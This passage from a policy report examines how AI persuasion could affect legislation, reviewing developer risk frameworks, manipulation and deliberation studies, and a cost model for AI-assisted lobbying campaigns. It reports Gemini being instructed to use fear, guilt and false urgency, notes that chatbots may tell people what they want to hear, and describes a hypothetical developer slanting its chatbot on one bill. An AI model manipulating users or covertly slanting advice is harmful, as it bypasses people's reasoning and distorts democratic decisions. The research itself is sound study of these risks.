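| Anthropic, 2024 version | No | None | None |
| EU Code | Yes | Each developer sets its own | Harm to democratic processes, and influence on high-stakes decision-makers |

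The EU Code comes closest to covering policy effects because it mentions decision-makers as possible targets, but it doesn't give developers a way to measure an effect on a decision. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, prohibits manipulative AI practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

OpenAI used to track persuasion. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version of the framework gave a model the highest risk level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Changing a policy can take far less persuasion, since two votes would have reversed the South Coast decision on gas appliances. Chen and colleagues also criticise how OpenAI tested for persuasion. It rated its o1 model a "medium" risk mainly because people judged the model's messages persuasive, but such judgements rarely match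 the effects that experiments find.

The current version of OpenAI's framework tracks only abilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It relies instead on rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse. OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security.

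Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The definition gives no number, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same result meets it. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March, and said its purpose was to track models that people could misuse in this way.

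Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out in 2024. It recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but thought researchers didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

### Counting manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's method for testing manipulation. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The paper counts this as a harm in itself, called process harm. If the manipulation also leads someone to a belief or action that is bad for them, the paper calls that outcome harm.

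They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. One of the policy questions in India was whether to replace farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment to each farming household. The experiments on policy had five steps:

1. Participants rated their view of the policy from 0 to 100.
2. About a third of them read six cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the policy with the AI for at least five rounds.
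3. For half of those who talked to the AI, its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had the same hidden goal, but its instructions ruled out deception and didn't mention the tactics.
4. Participants rated the policy again.
5. The researchers asked whether they would sign an anonymous petition and give up part of a bonus payment, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group.

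A second AI model measured process harm by checking each of Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

More manipulation didn't detectably increase the effect. On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs and won more promises to sign than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Neither version significantly increased donations. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in a change of belief, while those in which it attacked an opposing group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

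So counting tactics can't replace measuring effects. But an evaluation should still count tactics, because some are objectionable even when they fail. A campaign that sends a councillor forged letters has deceived her and used other people's names, whether or not she changes her vote.

The cards make a useful comparison because they were one-sided too. The results therefore show what a conversation adds to written arguments, rather than its effect compared with no arguments at all. But the test has large gaps for anyone interested in policy. The petitions and campaign groups were fictitious, and each participant saw a petition that matched their final opinion. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only individuals, not groups, and didn't test AI as a tool for writing material that other people then use. A model could therefore do badly on this test and still be very good at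 writing 20,000 different letters to a regulator.

They also suggest that small harms to individuals might add up to large ones for society, and treat their experiment as an indicator of that risk. Whether small effects add up depends on how people influence one another and how officials respond, and the experiment measured neither.

The results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to promise to sign or donate on policy questions, although the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often. A company that tested only in the United States could therefore misjudge the risk elsewhere, especially if it measured only beliefs.

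### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Measuring how much a chatbot changes people's views doesn't show whether its influence is bad. Someone who changes their mind after learning how a tax works hasn't necessarily been harmed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to separate good influence from bad without deciding which policies are right.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had time to consider the subject properly.

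Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade. The researchers then tested whether the proposals that gained support in the polls also gained support after the conversations.

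They generally did, both for ordinary political issues (p = 0.02) and for questions about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such pattern. The six chatbots also had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. Participants gave GPT-5 some of the lowest ratings for being accurate, compelling and enjoyable, which is another reason not to judge influence by asking people how good the messages were.

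Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the chatbot conversations didn't detectably change it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than a roomful of opponents would, though they didn't test this.

This benchmark detects a general bias better than a targeted one. Suppose the correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.40, and a developer then slants its chatbot on just one of the 65 proposals, where neither the polls nor the chatbot had moved opinion unusually far. If the slant moves opinion on that proposal by an extra two standard deviations of the chatbot's effects across all the proposals, the correlation falls only to about 0.39. Yet a company that wanted to influence policy might care about only one bill. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large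 differences individually, especially those that would benefit the chatbot's maker. An evaluator should probably treat that check as the main test.

About half of the proposals also concern chatbots themselves. The polls will go out of date; the researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Like Google DeepMind's test, this one measures only effects on individual users. It could show that a chatbot's influence resembles that of a fair discussion, but not whether any institution acts differently as a result.

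### Does the Breakout Scale measure impact?

Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale includes effects on institutions, since an influence operation that prompts a policy response is rated Category Six, the highest. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale in its reports on people who misuse its models. In its first such report on covert influence, in May 2024, OpenAI rated five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of them above Category Two.

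In one of the California campaigns, emails to the South Coast board went straight to officials and didn't need to spread online. The campaign belongs in Category Six if the emails changed the vote, but it might score near the bottom if they didn't. An analyst therefore has to know whether the campaign worked before choosing its category, and the scale provides no way to find out.

California's law against AI impersonation is also a policy response, so on a literal reading the campaign reached Category Six even if it didn't persuade any board members.

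Categories One to Five measure how far an operation spreads. They let an investigator report within days that nobody follows a network of fake accounts, which helps to stop journalists from exaggerating its importance. But a low score shouldn't count as evidence that an operation had no effect on policy, particularly if it targeted a few officials. Threat reports also cover only the operations that a company caught. If the most careful operators escape notice, the average score in these reports will be too low.

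### Five things to record

To estimate the effect on policy, an evaluator would need to know about five things.

- *Reach* is the share of the intended audience who have a real conversation with the AI or read what it wrote.
- *Action* is the extra share of those people who then do something an official could notice.
- *Gain* is how much of this a campaign without AI would have missed.
- *Response* is how much each extra action changes the chance of the decision.
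- *Secrecy* is the chance that officials don't discover the campaign and discount it.

The reach of AI persuasion in ordinary use is easy to misjudge. Anthropic's figures put elections at only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, and politics and social issues at about 6%. But Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each user had one conversation a day and the same shares applied, about 600,000 conversations a day would concern elections and about 7 million would concern politics and social issues. Those conversations would cover thousands of subjects, however, so a typical state bill might hardly come up.

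A campaign can also recruit its own audience. Suppose a group wants a 100-member state legislature to pass a bill. It shows a million residents an advert that offers a dollar for talking to a chatbot, which argues for the bill and asks them to contact their legislator. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, this would cost about $33,000. The increase in the bill's chance of passing that comes from using AI is

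1,000,000 × reach × action × gain × response × secrecy.

The last column of the table shows the result when one input moves between its low and high values and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Increase in the chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.1% (guess) | 0.9% (measured) | 3% (guess) | 0.02 to 0.45 points |
| Action | 0.5% (guess) | 3% (guess) | 13% (measured for petitions) | 0.02 to 0.59 points |
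| Gain | 10% (guess) | 33% (measured for opinions) | 57% (measured for opinions) | 0.04 to 0.23 points |
| Response, per 100 contacts | 0.01 points (guess) | 0.3 points (guess) | 2.6 points (derived from Michigan) | 0.005 to 1.2 points |
| Secrecy | 10% (guess) | 50% (guess) | 90% (guess) | 0.03 to 0.24 points |

With every input at its middle value, the advert produces 9,000 conversations and 270 contacts with legislators. A campaign without AI would have produced 90 fewer contacts. Those 90 extra contacts raise the bill's chance of passing by 0.27 percentage points if nobody discounts them, or by 0.14 points after allowing for discovery.

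The middle value for gain comes from Chen, Kalla and Le's comparison of chatbots with video adverts on immigration, and the high value from their comparison on the minimum wage. On immigration, the chatbots' 20-point effect was 6.5 points larger than the advert's, so about a third of the chatbots' effect was beyond what the advert achieved. Experiments with older models found no consistent advantage, which would make the gain zero.

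The high value for response combines two earlier figures. In the Michigan experiment, about 22 calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting a bill by 12 percentage points. In the imaginary chamber where support was evenly spread around a majority, each extra vote raised the bill's chance of passing by 4.8 points. The bill's chance therefore rises by 0.12 × 4.8 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.026 points per call, or about 2.6 points per 100 calls.

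Response has the largest effect on the result. Its high value is 260 times its low value, compared with 30 times for reach, 26 for action, 9 for secrecy and about 6 for gain. Most of these limits are guesses, so the ranking is too, but response would still rank first unless better evidence narrowed its range to less than thirtyfold. Some of that range comes from real differences between bills rather than ignorance, so an evaluator who knows that a bill has a safe majority can set response close to zero.

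The estimated effect ranges from practically zero, with every input at its low value, to 52 points, with every input at its high value. The 52-point figure isn't a realistic forecast, because all five inputs are unlikely to be high at once. It also assumes that each contact adds as much as the last, even though in Michigan 65 calls had no more effect than 22. With every input high, a campaign without AI would already have produced about 17 contacts for each legislator.

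### Is persuasion a lesser risk?

In 2025 Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies at that point, because it was so hard to get people to talk to them. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion strengthened their case by finding little effect even among regular users. The scenario's middle estimate, a rise of 0.14 points, also fits this view, since many campaigns would gain more than that from hiring one more organiser.

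A year later, three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, were more worried. They had found that newer models beat campaign adverts, and they warned that people increasingly rely on AI for political information, which someone who gained control of a widely used system could exploit. That person wouldn't have to pay for an audience. They also found that safeguards did little to prevent one-sided persuasion, since the chatbots argued their assigned side in all but one conversation. But arguing for a higher minimum wage in a survey is a legitimate use, so this doesn't show that the same models would help with fraud.

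Critics of OpenAI's decision, such as thezvi, accept that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argue that developers should still track it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators (Fortune, 2025).

The decision can be tested against OpenAI's published criteria. A tracked ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The effects of persuasion on policy could be large enough to meet the severity criterion, since the US government spends about $7 trillion a year and one change to a major programme could move hundreds of billions of dollars. But whether that counts as damage depends on whether the change was a good idea, and a developer can't decide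 that without taking a political side.

The other criteria are harder for persuasion to meet. Mass forgery is now cheaper and harder to spot, but it is not new. People forged millions of comments to the US government in 2017, well before chatbots. Legislatures can usually repeal a bad law, and nobody can yet reliably measure an AI's effect on policy. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable argument for treating persuasion differently from biological weapons. Its argument for not studying persuasion at all is weaker, because its framework also lists research categories for abilities that don't yet meet the criteria, and persuasion isn't on that list either.

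Part of the disagreement is about how AI persuasion could affect policy. The evidence that persuasion is a lesser risk comes almost entirely from attempts to change the minds of ordinary citizens. We can infer little from it about forged letters to officials or slanted advice to their staff, which could have a large effect on policy by influencing only a few readers. Developers could test the letters cheaply by asking people who have worked in legislators' offices to sort genuine letters from AI-written ones and to say how much weight they would give each group.

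### Who has the data?

Each organisation can see only part of the process. An AI company can count how often its users discuss a bill or ask for help writing to a legislator, but it can't tell whether they send the letter. An advocacy platform has records of who clicked "send" and who paid for the campaign. Agencies and legislators' offices know what arrived and when, and sometimes what staff thought of it. Researchers can design a fair comparison, but they need the others to cooperate. Researchers who studied hidden persuasion had to build their own chatbot platform and find users for it.

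Linking these records person by person would be dangerous because it could show a government what its citizens had privately discussed with a chatbot. Weekly totals would be safer. An AI company could publish the number of conversations in each state where people asked for help contacting a legislator, leaving out any number small enough to identify someone. Legislatures could publish how many messages they received on each bill. If both numbers rose suddenly, the company could check its own logs to see whether one campaign's instructions to a chatbot had caused the rise, without handing over anyone's conversations.

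Companies have little reason to volunteer figures that might embarrass them, so regulators may have to require disclosure. Even then, the totals would miss campaigns that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Only the recipients would have records of those campaigns. If an agency kept the technical details of each message and regularly phoned a random sample of the people named as senders, it would learn about forgery whichever model the campaign used.

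### Experimenting on real decisions

The most informative experiments would also be the hardest to justify, because they could change real laws. In a normal study of persuasion, researchers can ask for consent beforehand and explain the study afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues had an ethics committee oversee their work, and they made participants watch a video about the experiment and pass a quiz on it before leaving. A debrief like this can correct a false belief about farm subsidies, but it can't undo a law that the experiment helped to pass, and the people who have to live under that law never agreed to take part.

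An experiment has to affect more people to give a more reliable result. To reliably detect a rise from 30% to 35% in the chance that a policy is adopted, researchers would need about 1,400 decisions with a campaign and 1,400 without. If the campaign does have that effect, the experiment will change about 70 decisions (1,400 × 0.05). A smaller study would change fewer decisions, but it would probably fail to detect the effect, which would make the interference hard to justify.

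Several designs reduce the problem. Researchers could work with groups that were going to campaign anyway and randomly choose which of them get help from an AI. If they offered the same help to both sides across many decisions, the experiment wouldn't favour one side overall, although it could still change individual results. They could also choose decisions that few people would object to, as in the Brazilian experiment on tax reminders, but a result about reminder letters may not apply to decisions about abortion or gas heaters.

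Experiments on officials also use public time. The GPT-3 experiment took up time that legislators' staff could have spent on real constituents, and some legislators might reasonably trust their mail less afterwards. Researchers could instead ask offices to agree in advance to receive some test messages over the next six months, without knowing which ones they were. They would record how staff summarised public opinion on a bill, then reveal the test messages before the vote. This would measure whether AI-written mail changes how staff perceive public opinion, one of the least understood steps, without changing any law. Staff who expected test messages might be more suspicious than usual, so the study would probably underestimate the effect on offices that weren't expecting any.
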